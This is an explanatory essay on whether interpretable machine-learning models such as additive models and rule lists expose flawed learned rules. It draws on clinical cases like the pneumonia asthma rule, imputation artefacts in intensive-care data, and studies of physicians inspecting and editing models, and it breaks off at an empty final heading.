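# Do inherently interpretable models reveal the flawed rules they learned?

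## What makes a model inherently interpretable, and what counts as a flawed rule?

An inherently interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose computation a person can read directly. Hospitals, courts and lenders already use simple models of this kind, and some computer scientists want them to replace more opaque ones wherever a wrong prediction can hurt someone. These scientists argue, in part, that a person who reads the model before anyone uses it will notice a harmful pattern and remove it.

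Such a model starts from a table of past cases. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses a table of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. Each row is a patient. Forty-six columns are features, or input variables, such as age and heart rate, and one more column, the target, records whether the patient died. Training is an automatic search for a rule that computes the target from the features with as little error as possible. The finished model predicts a new patient's probability of death from their features, so that a hospital can admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

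Many trained models are "black boxes" that people cannot understand, either because they combine their features in millions of steps or because a company keeps the formula secret. A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box produced by a separate method after training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no such explanation can match its model on every input, since a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary.

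### The main model classes

Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, multiplies the feature's value by that weight, and adds up the products and a constant. The logistic function then turns the sum s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is always between 0 and 1. The sum s is called the log-odds because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p).

A point score replaces the weights with small whole numbers that a doctor can add up without a computer. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, give the example of CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke. It assigns one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or "mini-stroke". A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 1.9%, a total of 3 to 5.9%, and the maximum of 6 to 18.2%. A panel of experts chose those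 points. Other scores are derived from a fitted model. *Pre-AF 13* (2026), which predicts a heart-rhythm disorder, divides the nine coefficients of a linear model by the smallest one and rounds the results. Rounding can distort the probabilities, so Ustun and Rudin use an algorithm that searches directly for the best whole-number points.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first condition that holds determines the prediction. A decision tree arranges the same kind of condition as a series of forks, and one can always redraw either form as the other. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) trained a rule list on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. It predicts "yes" for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three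 prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and "no" for everybody else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in US courts that takes more than 130 inputs. Anyone can see that the list predicts "yes" for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, and can object. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists only predict, and are unfit for making policy because they are not causal.

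Symbolic regression looks for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. A program builds candidate formulas from the features, constants, and operations such as addition, division, logarithms and sines. It penalises complexity, so it keeps extra symbols only if they improve the fit enough. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods, including one such program, PySR. PySR produces a range of formulas, from short and crude to long and accurate, and a scoring rule then picks one.

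### Additive models and how to read one

An additive model keeps the sum in logistic regression but replaces each weight with a curve:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the target and E[y] is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome like death is its probability. The link function g converts that probability to log-odds, and the constant b₀ is the baseline. Each term fⱼ depends on a single feature xⱼ, so a curve can show it. Each term fᵢⱼ depends on a pair of features, so a heat map can show it. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. Because no term depends on more than two features, a set of plots describes the model completely. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) defines a "glass-box" model by this property.

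The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular additive model that Microsoft researchers released with the software package InterpretML. It builds its curves from many small decision trees, using a procedure that Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021) describe in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*. The program first sorts the values of each continuous feature into bins with roughly equal numbers of cases. It then grows a shallow tree using only the first feature, multiplies the tree's outputs by a small number called the learning rate, and stores the result for each bin as the first version of that feature's curve. Next, it computes the residuals, the part of the target that the model does not yet predict, and fits a tree to them using only the second feature. After the last feature, it returns to the first and begins another round. Nori, Jenkins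 and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, recommend a learning rate of 0.01 and 5,000 rounds. Steps this small keep the order of the features from mattering and help when features carry overlapping information. Because each tree uses only one feature, the program can merge all the trees for age, for example, into a single lookup table that a reader can use instead of the trees.

After fitting the single-feature curves, the program ranks the possible pairs of features by how much they would improve the predictions and adds the best few as pair terms. Caruana and colleagues used an earlier implementation of the same kind of model. They kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs in their pneumonia model, which had 56 terms in all.

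Van Ness and colleagues point out that raising one curve by 1 and lowering another by 1 would leave every prediction unchanged. To remove this ambiguity and make the curves readable, developers shift each term until it averages zero over the training data and adjust the baseline to compensate. A value above zero then means a higher risk than the baseline, and an editor can delete a whole term without biasing the predictions.

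Reading off a prediction takes only addition. The pneumonia model has a baseline of about −2.2, and 1/(1 + e^2.2) is about 10%. Take a patient of 86 with a fever above 41.5 °C, whose other terms happen to cancel out. Age adds 0.35 and the fever about 1.0:

−2.2 + 0.35 + 1.0 = −0.85

Since 1/(1 + e^0.85) is about 0.30, the predicted risk of death has risen from 10% to 30%. The terms add up in log-odds, not percentage points, so their effect on the probability depends on the patient's starting risk. The same age and fever would raise a 50% risk to 79%.

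### Interpretable in which sense?

All of these models are reputed to be interpretable, but Lipton (2018) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word covers several different properties. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each part, including each input, makes sense on its own. It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it reaches a unique solution.

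A model can easily have some of these properties and lack others. Anyone can simulate the list about reoffending. An EBM with dozens of curves is hard to simulate, although each curve is clear, so Billa and colleagues class EBMs as decomposable, and small trees and symbolic formulas as simulatable. A linear model with several thousand terms is less interpretable still. Its training is well understood, but nobody can simulate it, and its parts make sense only if its features do. Features that engineers have built by combining others often don't make sense.

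Even a weight on a plain feature can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining can change the graphs of the remaining features. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep tree.

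Caruana and colleagues faced the problem of size with their second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, and at one minute per graph a doctor would need about 74 hours to look at them all. They showed only the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. This partly explains those three predictions but would not reveal a bad rule among the other terms.

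In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) propose a more forgiving test, which is whether a user can predict how changing one feature would change the output. A linear model with thousands of word weights passes, because each weight shows how the output would change if that word were removed. This is enough to check a particular feature, but only if the reader already suspects it.

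There is no agreed definition of inherent interpretability. Rudin thinks a general definition is impossible because what helps a reader differs from field to field. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, argue that existing definitions do not tell designers what to build. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, says the field still lacks a general theory and proposes one. Decomposability probably matters most for catching bad rules, along with having few enough parts that someone will read them all.

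### Three kinds of flawed rule

A flawed rule is a learned pattern that would cause wrong or harmful decisions in the model's intended use, even if it fits the training data.

Some flawed rules come from how people recorded the data. In the pneumonia table, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, a code meaning that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model's curve still covers that range, so a hospital that entered a true reading of 75 would get a prediction from a part of the curve with no data behind it. The table also uses 0 for a missing or presumed-normal result on blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage, and the model lowers the risk of patients with that code. Caruana and colleagues suspect that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. If so, the rule reflects the doctors'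 judgement, and it would stop working in a hospital that tested everyone.

Other flawed rules rely on a true association that would mislead the people making a decision. Van Ness and colleagues mention that a visit from a priest can be a strong predictor of death, and that a model relying on it would do poorly in the many health systems that may not record such visits. *Confounding by treatment*, in which a group looks low-risk in the data because it was treated well, is more dangerous. Several models have rated pneumonia patients with asthma safer than average for this reason. Whether such a rule is flawed depends on its use. It would help a hospital forecast deaths under its present routines, but a hospital that used it to choose whom to send home could deny those patients the care that made them safe.

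A model can also be flawed because it predicts the wrong target. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to pick out patients for extra care. The algorithm predicts the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients therefore had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues found this by comparing the scores with medical records. Reading the terms of an additive model trained on the same target might not have helped much, because the error is in the choice of target, y, and every curve could still be a sensible account of what drives costs.

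Accuracy on held-out data exposes none of these flaws. Developers usually set aside a random part of their table, train the model on the rest, and measure how well it predicts the held-out cases. The held-out patients come from the same hospitals as the rest, with the same codes for missing values, the same treatment habits and the same target column. In Lipton's example, the only orange objects in a set of pictures are basketballs, so a model that labels every orange object a basketball will do well on the held-out pictures too.

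A model that has learned flawed rules can even get the best test score. The standard measure for the pneumonia models is the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on 4,352 held-out patients. The additive model with pair terms, which contained the heart-rate artefact and the asthma rule, had the highest AUC, at 0.857.

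## Which flawed rules have been found by reading a model?

The asthma rule dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to lower the cost of treating pneumonia by identifying patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They studied 14,199 patients who had been in hospital at 78 US sites between July 1987 and December 1988. Their paper, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997), compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learned rules.

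*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner, which first collected a large number of if-then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". A second program then picked a subset, counting a death in the low-risk group up to 80 times as heavily as a survivor in the high-risk group. The doctors on the project wanted no more than about 1% of the low-risk group to die. When each such death counted 30 times as heavily, the rules put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in that group, and 15 of them (1%) died.

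On one of the project's datasets, the program learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was confounding by treatment, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that their death rate fell below average. Caruana, who worked on the original study, reported this with colleagues in 2015. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma as an input but do not print the rule.

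Logistic regression had learned the same thing, as a negative weight on asthma, and the researchers could fix it by changing the weight to zero or a positive number. The neural network was harder to check because it passed 63 inputs through eight hidden units using about 600 weights, none of which gave the effect of asthma on its own. The team assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that by dropping the feature or retraining without asthmatics, but they worried about patterns they didn't know about. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, the network might recommend sending pregnant women home if they had also received unusually aggressive care. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients, although the network was more accurate. The loss of accuracy may have been small, since Cooper and colleagues found no statistically significant difference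 between the two models' error rates on the 14,199 patients.

The rule learner was only loosely readable. The versions that Cooper and colleagues tested had between 90 and 427 rules each, and when rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program combined them by a weighted vote. Someone could recognise a bad rule in such a list, but could not easily tell how much it mattered.

### The terms that the first study missed

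In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on these patients, and it learned the asthma rule again. Two others of its 56 terms also looked suspicious, because they lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The first study had not recognised either problem. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier or more care, and said they would remove or edit the terms if further investigation confirmed this.

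In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) measured the three effects on the same data. Asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18%, and chest pain by more than 30%. The original team had not noticed the chest pain effect, the largest of the three. The effects multiply, so a patient with none of these conditions and a predicted risk of 10% would drop below 5% if all three were added to the record and nothing else changed.

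The curve alone doesn't show what the chest-pain term means. The only chest pain in the 1997 list of variables is *pleuritic* pain, the sharp kind that comes with breathing and that pneumonia itself can cause. The 2015 paper calls the feature "history of chest pain", which sounds more like a heart complaint. Early treatment could explain a low death rate in either case, but a doctor judging the term would probably think of different patients depending on the label.

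### Flaws that come from missing values

Reading the curves has also exposed flaws in how hospitals and data scientists record missing measurements. In the pneumonia table, for example, a code of 0 replaces normal heart rates, leaving a gap in the readings. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) put the gap at 38 to 125. They found that an EBM adds 0.22 to the log-odds of anyone whose pulse falls in that range and subtracts 0.04 for the code 0. With the other terms at zero, a patient with a healthy pulse of 75 has a predicted risk of about 12% if a nurse enters the number and just under 10% if the nurse leaves it out.

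Chen and colleagues write that earlier users of the data had not noticed this problem, but the coding was documented. A footnote in the 1997 study explains that the database records both normal and missing values as zero, and the table above it gives the normal range for heart rate as anything up to 124. A careful reader could have predicted a problem from this documentation, although the curve showed how the coding affected a model and the footnote did not.

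The second case comes from MIMIC-II, a public dataset of intensive-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One of its features is the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. Low values mean failing lungs, and values around 1,000 are healthy. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues trained an additive model in which a small neural network computes each curve (*Neural Additive Models*, 2020). The predicted risk of death dropped suddenly at a ratio of 332, although patients just above and just below it were at higher risk.

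The cause was imputation, which means filling in missing values before training. Most patients had no P/F measurement, and someone had given them all the average of the measured values, 332. In the version of the data that Chen and colleagues used, the average was 323.6 and 60% of patients lacked a measurement. These patients mostly had healthy lungs, because a doctor can skip the test after pinching a fingertip and seeing the colour return quickly. The model therefore learned that a ratio of about 323 is safe. It predicted well for the 60%, so its overall accuracy hardly suffered, but it would also treat patients with a measured ratio of 323 as safe, although their risk is elevated.

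Chen and colleagues built a program to find such spikes. It calculates how sharply each curve bends at every bin and flags the most extreme 5% or so. If a flagged bin contains the feature's average, the imputation is probably doing harm. The program flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II. One was heart rate, where the spike was so small that the researchers had not seen it on the graph.

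More sophisticated imputation was no safer. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements, one using many decision trees and the other using the most similar patients. Most of the missing P/F ratios should have been near 1,000, but both methods filled in much lower numbers. This mixed healthy people in with sick ones and lowered the predicted risk for ratios from 0 to 800. The resulting error could endanger more patients than the spike and is harder to spot on the curve.

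The same study used EBMs to find out why values are missing. If values go missing by chance, patients without them should have average risk, so the curve's value for a "missing" code should be close to zero, which a statistical test can check. In simulations with 20% or 30% of values missing by chance, the test raised a false alarm in 0.5% of datasets, compared with 5.5% to 7% for the standard method, Little's test. It did worse than Little's test when 10% were missing. It also failed to detect about a tenth of the cases in which values were not missing by chance, whereas Little's test detected all such cases. Chen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a measurement would be missing. Sodium tended to be missing when bilirubin was, because the larger blood panel includes both tests. This pattern comes from how the hospital orders tests, but a risk model can easily use it as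 if it described the patients.

### Round numbers and treatment thresholds

Some strange shapes seem to come from the rules doctors follow. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, risk rises as systolic blood pressure approaches 175, 200 and 225, and dips a little just past each number. They think doctors probably start or intensify treatment at these levels, so a patient slightly above a threshold gets the treatment and does better than an untreated patient slightly below it.

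Lengerich and colleagues turned this idea into a systematic search. They first simulated four kinds of treatment benefit, each with strict or loose adherence to a threshold. When doctors waited too long and applied the threshold strictly, risk rose up to the threshold and then dropped sharply. When they waited too long but applied it loosely, the risk curve had a hump instead. The researchers then trained EBMs and looked for both shapes, using 100 resampled versions of the data to see which details were stable.

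To test for a cliff, they replace the jump in a curve f with a straight slope between its neighbouring points, giving an altered curve f̃, and compare how well the two fit the recorded deaths Y:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

A large T means a sudden jump fits better than a gradual change. To find a hump, they look for places where the curve stops rising and starts to fall. They ignore valleys because the bottom of a valley is usually the healthy range.

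They applied this to the old pneumonia data and to three editions of MIMIC, which contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays and together span three decades at one hospital. Some artefacts faded over time. The jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 in the oldest edition are smoother in later ones, although a jump at 80 remains. The steep effect of blood urea nitrogen, the kidney-related test, also shrank.

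Other flaws persisted or grew. Blood sodium is normally between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre, and the risk of death rises above that range, as expected. But in all three editions the risk starts to fall at 150, and patients above 155 are less likely to die than patients at 145. For creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, risk peaks at 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre and falls at higher readings. This hump became more pronounced in the newest edition. A hospital that allocated care by these curves might take it from the sickest patients.

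Lengerich and colleagues also checked which treatments the patients received. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the sodium levels where risk fell, and the use of continuous dialysis jumped at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. This is better evidence than the 2015 paper offers for the asthma rule, which it attributes to intensive care without giving figures on who received it. Still, treatment and risk changing at the same level does not prove that one caused the other. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies would be needed to establish the cause, and that some jumps may reflect sparse data.

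They also suggest, based on these curves, that if dialysis helps people with very high creatinine so much, perhaps doctors should offer it to people with moderately high levels too. The shape that makes the model unsafe for allocating care would then be useful evidence about how to improve that care.

### Repairing a model

An editor can make two simple repairs to a bad term in an additive model: delete it, which sets its contribution to zero for everyone, or redraw it. Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat asthmatics like other patients, but Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatics are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. A model for triage should therefore add risk for asthma. Nobody can estimate how much from the data, because every patient in it was in hospital, so a doctor has to judge the new value.

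*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a free program for making such edits. The user selects part of a curve and drags it up or down, replaces it with a straight line, or forces it to rise steadily. To make a curve rise steadily, the program finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to bins with more patients. In one example, a doctor replaces a sudden jump in pneumonia risk with a gradual increase from age 81 to 87. A history panel records every edit so that others can examine or undo it.

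The program also recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, for all the test patients or for a chosen group. This helps catch clumsy changes, but it can discourage good ones. Caruana points out in his lecture slides, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that a model scores higher on the test for learning patterns like the asthma rule. A doctor who makes the asthma term safe for triage should therefore expect the measured accuracy to fall slightly.

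Correlated features are a more serious difficulty, because deleting a term removes only that term's share of a pattern. In the pneumonia data, an asthmatic may also have chronic lung disease or a wheeze, and each of these has its own column. Another column counts how many of ten conditions, including asthma, a patient has. If training put some of the benefit of intensive care into the terms for these columns, it stays in the model after the asthma term is deleted. Removing the whole pattern requires examining the related terms too, including any pair terms that involve asthma.

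Removing the asthma column *before* training would be worse. The other terms would shift to compensate, spreading the pattern to places where nobody would think to look. In his slides, Caruana therefore advises developers to keep potentially problematic features, let the model become as biased as it can, and edit it afterwards. To show what else is unusual about the patients an edit affects, GAM Changer compares their distribution on every other feature with that of the whole training set and lists the features with the biggest differences first.

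Few actual repairs have been documented. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a follow-up paper on *GAM Changer*, describes two in medicine, in which doctors on the development team edited models of pneumonia and sepsis risk. People can also use the program to make a model worse, and its developers call for research on how to audit and regulate editing. They had not yet worked out general principles for when to edit a model.

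### The same curve can be right or wrong

Caruana's slides describe the unedited pneumonia model, including its asthma rule, as a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under their usual care. To tell whether the curve is flawed, a reader also needs to know how the model will be used and how doctors treated the patients in the data.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) make this point against the 2015 paper in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*. The model was trained to predict how likely a patient is to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient is to survive at home. The original team, Ambrosino and colleagues, had warned that any model trained on these data relies on the assumption that patients who do well in hospital would do no worse outside it, and they planned to test the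 assumption on data that included outpatients. Lasko and colleagues credit the interpretable model with showing where the assumption fails. They object that Caruana and colleagues then patched the terms that looked odd, when the real problem was that the model predicted survival with hospital care instead of survival at home.

This seems right, and it limits what reading a model can achieve. People noticed the asthma term because its sign was wrong. Suppose another condition would triple the odds of death at home, but hospital care limits the increase to 50%. The model's term for it would raise the predicted risk, as a doctor would expect, so nobody would object. Yet a patient with that condition who was sent home would face twice the odds of death that the model predicted. Good care probably shrinks many terms without reversing them.

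A reviewer can also catch this kind of error without looking at a curve, by asking how the developers built the dataset. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of models for Covid-19, examines how developers handled treatment that patients received after the prediction. If developers ignored that treatment, any kind of model will estimate risk under the treatment policy of the hospital that supplied the data. Caruana and colleagues defend editing on the grounds that varying patients' care just to get cleaner data is usually unethical, so developers often have to work with the data that exist.

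### A record of successes

Caruana is an author of every paper cited here that reports finding a flaw by reading an additive model, from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all the examples come from two datasets, the pneumonia table and MIMIC. Researchers who know these data well, and who have seen the asthma rule before, are probably better at spotting the next suspicious curve than a hospital's staff would be. They also choose which curves to publish. The examples therefore don't show how often an ordinary reader would find a flaw. This doesn't make the findings false, and other researchers can check some of them, such as the spike at the average P/F ratio, because the MIMIC data are available to them.

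Some suspicious curves also turn out to be fine, so deleting every surprising term would remove some good ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that AIDS *lowers* the predicted risk of death in intensive care, which resembles the asthma rule. The doctors they consulted thought this was probably correct, since AIDS is relatively treatable and a patient admitted for it is less likely to have been admitted for something deadlier. Other oddities remain unexplained, such as a dip in risk at a bilirubin level of about 35.

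Caruana claims in his slides that such problems appear every time his group applies a readable model to a new dataset. If so, flaws are common and a practised reader will usually find some. The claim doesn't cover how many flaws the reader overlooks, and the published cases offer only hints. The Pittsburgh team recognised the asthma rule but not the problems with lung disease and chest pain. Chen and colleagues missed one of the four spikes that their program flagged, but that comparison covers only one type of flaw and uses the program's output as the ground truth.

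## When physicians read a whole model, how much do they catch?

Someone has to read every term in a model and record a verdict on each to know what share are suspect. A team at University Hospital Münster in Germany did this in a study published in 2022. The team wanted to predict which patients would die or need intensive or intermediate care again within three days of moving from intensive care to an ordinary ward. Its data covered 15,589 intensive care stays between 2006 and 2019, of which 891 (5.7%) were followed by one of these outcomes.

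The hospital's records supplied 169 variables, many of them measured repeatedly during a stay. An EBM cannot take a series of measurements as input, so the team summarised each series by its median, minimum, maximum, spread and trend over several time windows. This produced 1,423 features, far too many to read one by one. A program therefore selected the most important terms, with a limit of 80 single-feature terms and 20 pair terms. It selected 80 single-feature terms and five pair terms.

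A senior physician from the intensive-care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data systems, and the model's developer then went through all 85 terms together. This took four hours, or about three minutes per term. They had agreed beforehand to look for four kinds of problem, and a term could have more than one.

The physicians flagged 33 of the 85 terms (39%) and removed 18 (21%). They called 17 terms impossible to interpret and removed ten. They thought 13 contradicted medical knowledge and removed six. They attributed eight to artefacts in the data and removed six. They found no term that encoded a disparity in health care, but this is weak reassurance, because the automatic selection had already left out sex and the route of admission, and a disparity could still affect predictions through an ordinary laboratory value.

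More than half of the removed terms were ones the doctors could not interpret, rather than ones shown to be harmful. They included all five pair terms, which were also the five most important terms in the model, with about 14% of the total importance between them. One combined a patient's age with the spread of base excess, a measure of the blood's acid balance, over three days. Another combined the number of constipation drugs with the white blood cell count. The doctors could see what each heat map showed but could not work out what it meant for a patient. Two specialists in fainting used the same criterion for *A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department*. They went through a set of learned rules, filtered out those whose clinical meaning was unclear, and selected 20.

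Conversely, the team kept seven terms that the Münster readers thought contradicted medical knowledge. It removed a term only if the problem was clear and affected a range of values with many patients.

The most concrete discovery concerned partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots. From histograms of the patients' values, shown next to each curve, the readers recognised that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured clotting time. The model had learned its curves from older data, so they no longer fitted the laboratory's new values. Nobody had raised this problem before the inspection. It accounts for five of the 18 removals, because the model used clotting time in five terms. The curves alone might not have revealed the problem, since a curve learned from the old measurements can look sensible.

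### Did the inspection make the model more accurate?

The answer depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. The team measured accuracy on recent patients it had kept out of training. Besides the AUC, it used the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all alarm thresholds. Random alarms would score about 0.06 here.

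| Model | Terms | AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single-feature terms | 1,423 | 0.652 | 0.151 |
| Selected single-feature terms | 80 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| The same, plus five pair terms | 85 | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| After inspection | 67 | 0.680 | 0.119 |

The inspected model had a better AUC and PR-AUC than the 85-term model the doctors read, and the team took this as a sign that it would generalise better. Its AUC was higher than that of the model using all 1,423 features, but its PR-AUC was lower. It was no better on either measure than the 80 single-feature terms.

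Adding the pair terms had lowered the AUC from 0.681 to 0.646, so a program that never added them would have matched the inspected model without a doctor's help. The 13 single-feature terms that the readers also removed made almost no difference to the AUC and may have slightly lowered the PR-AUC. All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty, which is about 0.02 or 0.03 for most of the figures. The inspection may still have made the model safer, but we can't tell from these numbers.

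### The readers' own doubts

In comments recorded during the four hours, team members said that most terms had at least a trace of one of the four problems. The hardest part was therefore deciding which terms were flawed enough to remove, and many were borderline. The team called its own rule for removal vague and expected that other readers would often disagree with its decisions. Members also found it difficult to judge one measurement at a time, because doctors normally weigh many measurements together, along with the patient's history.

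The readers noticed that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. They also noticed that when a term was hard to understand, they were more inclined to trust that the model had found something useful. The second habit is more worrying, because strange terms are what readers should question when they inspect a model.

*Interpretability, Then What?* gives an explanation it doesn't test when it describes how a doctor edited a model of sepsis treatment trained on 26,564 children. One feature was the child's breaths per minute minus the normal rate for their age. The predicted risk was lowest at about −5 instead of 0. The paper says this makes sense because healthy adults breathe at the lower end of the official adult range. That may be right, but the explanation relies on adults, and the patients were children.

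The same doctor was stricter with the temperature curve. Risk peaked at about 96 °F, and the doctor knew of no physiological reason why 96 °F should be more dangerous than 95 °F, so the team smoothed the peak away. It also flattened a dip between 103 and 104 °F. The doctor worried that a child whose temperature fell in one of these dips might die because the model failed to raise an alarm. Smoothing keeps the rest of the curve, whereas the Münster team either kept or removed whole terms.

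### Reading a curve is easier than judging it

An earlier experiment at the same hospital tested two skills that an inspection requires separately. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) gave twelve doctors eight terms, four shown as curves and four as heat maps, from a model that predicts death in hospital. The team that chose the terms judged that two of the curves and two of the heat maps agreed with medical knowledge and that the rest contradicted it. The doctors had no experience with such models and prepared by watching a ten-minute video.

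The doctors first read values off the graphs and got 91% right. They then judged statements about each graph's shape, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They judged 83% of 360 statements correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Specialists did best, at 89%, and residents worst, at 78%. The doctors typically rated their confidence in their understanding as "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can read these graphs but warn that doctors may overestimate how well they do it.

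Finally, each doctor decided whether each term should stay in the model. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some doctors kept nearly every term and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only graphs that matched what they knew. Half of the terms were meant to contradict medical knowledge, but the twelve doctors did not consistently reject those or any others.

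The three readers behind the 2022 Münster counts discussed each term until they agreed, so their results don't record individual disagreement. Another team of three might have removed a similar number of terms, but probably not the same ones. In the 2020 test, doctors answered questions about heat maps about as well as questions about curves. The 2022 readers could also read the heat maps, but the pair terms went wrong because the readers had no medical knowledge about those pairs to compare the maps with.

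### Judging the patients before seeing the answer

Hiding what a model learned can stop readers from deferring to it. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, did this with data from 24,508 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-II. They grew many small decision trees, turned the paths into about 2,000 if-then rules, and kept the 126 that a logistic regression found useful for predicting death. Each rule describes a group of patients, such as those under 74 with a low consciousness score.

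Fifteen clinicians saw each group's description but not its death rate. They rated the group's risk on a five-point scale, from much lower to much higher than average. This took them 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. The researchers then ranked the rules twice, by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate, and subtracted one rank from the other:

ΔRank = rank in the data − rank according to the clinicians

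The two rankings mostly agreed. Gennatas and colleagues examined the 12 rules where they differed most, six in each direction, and one of those rules led them to a coding error. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how responsive a patient is, and staff cannot assess this properly when the patient has a breathing tube. The database gave these patients the lowest possible score, as if they were in a deep coma. Of the 6,493 patients with a tube, 19% died, compared with 28% of the 1,236 patients without one whose scores were really that low. Researchers had used the dataset for years and largely ignored the error.

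Two more rules involved the P/F ratio, the measure of lung function that also caused the spike at the average value. The clinicians expected patients with high ratios to do well. But most patients with a measured ratio had a breathing tube, and most patients without a tube had no measurement. The rule's threshold was just above the average used to fill in missing values, so it selected patients whose ratio staff had measured. Among patients above that threshold, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The model was using the ratio as a proxy for having a tube. Gennatas and colleagues credit Caruana and a colleague with pointing out the missing-value problem.

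In about half of the 12 cases, however, the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They underestimated the danger of high bilirubin and high blood urea nitrogen, which other research had already established, and overestimated the danger of being over 80. A large disagreement is a good reason to investigate a rule, but not enough reason to delete it.

This study also tested whether dropping disputed rules helps, which the Münster team could not do. Dropping them made predictions worse for held-out patients from the same years as the training data, but dropping the most disputed rules made predictions better for patients from the following four years. Keeping only the 53 rules with the closest agreement made them worse again, probably because too little of the model was left. This is the best evidence here that clinicians' objections contain information that an ordinary accuracy test misses. However,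 it relies on the average opinion of fifteen people, whereas each of the twelve doctors in the 2020 test decided alone.

### How often do clinicians inspect a model?

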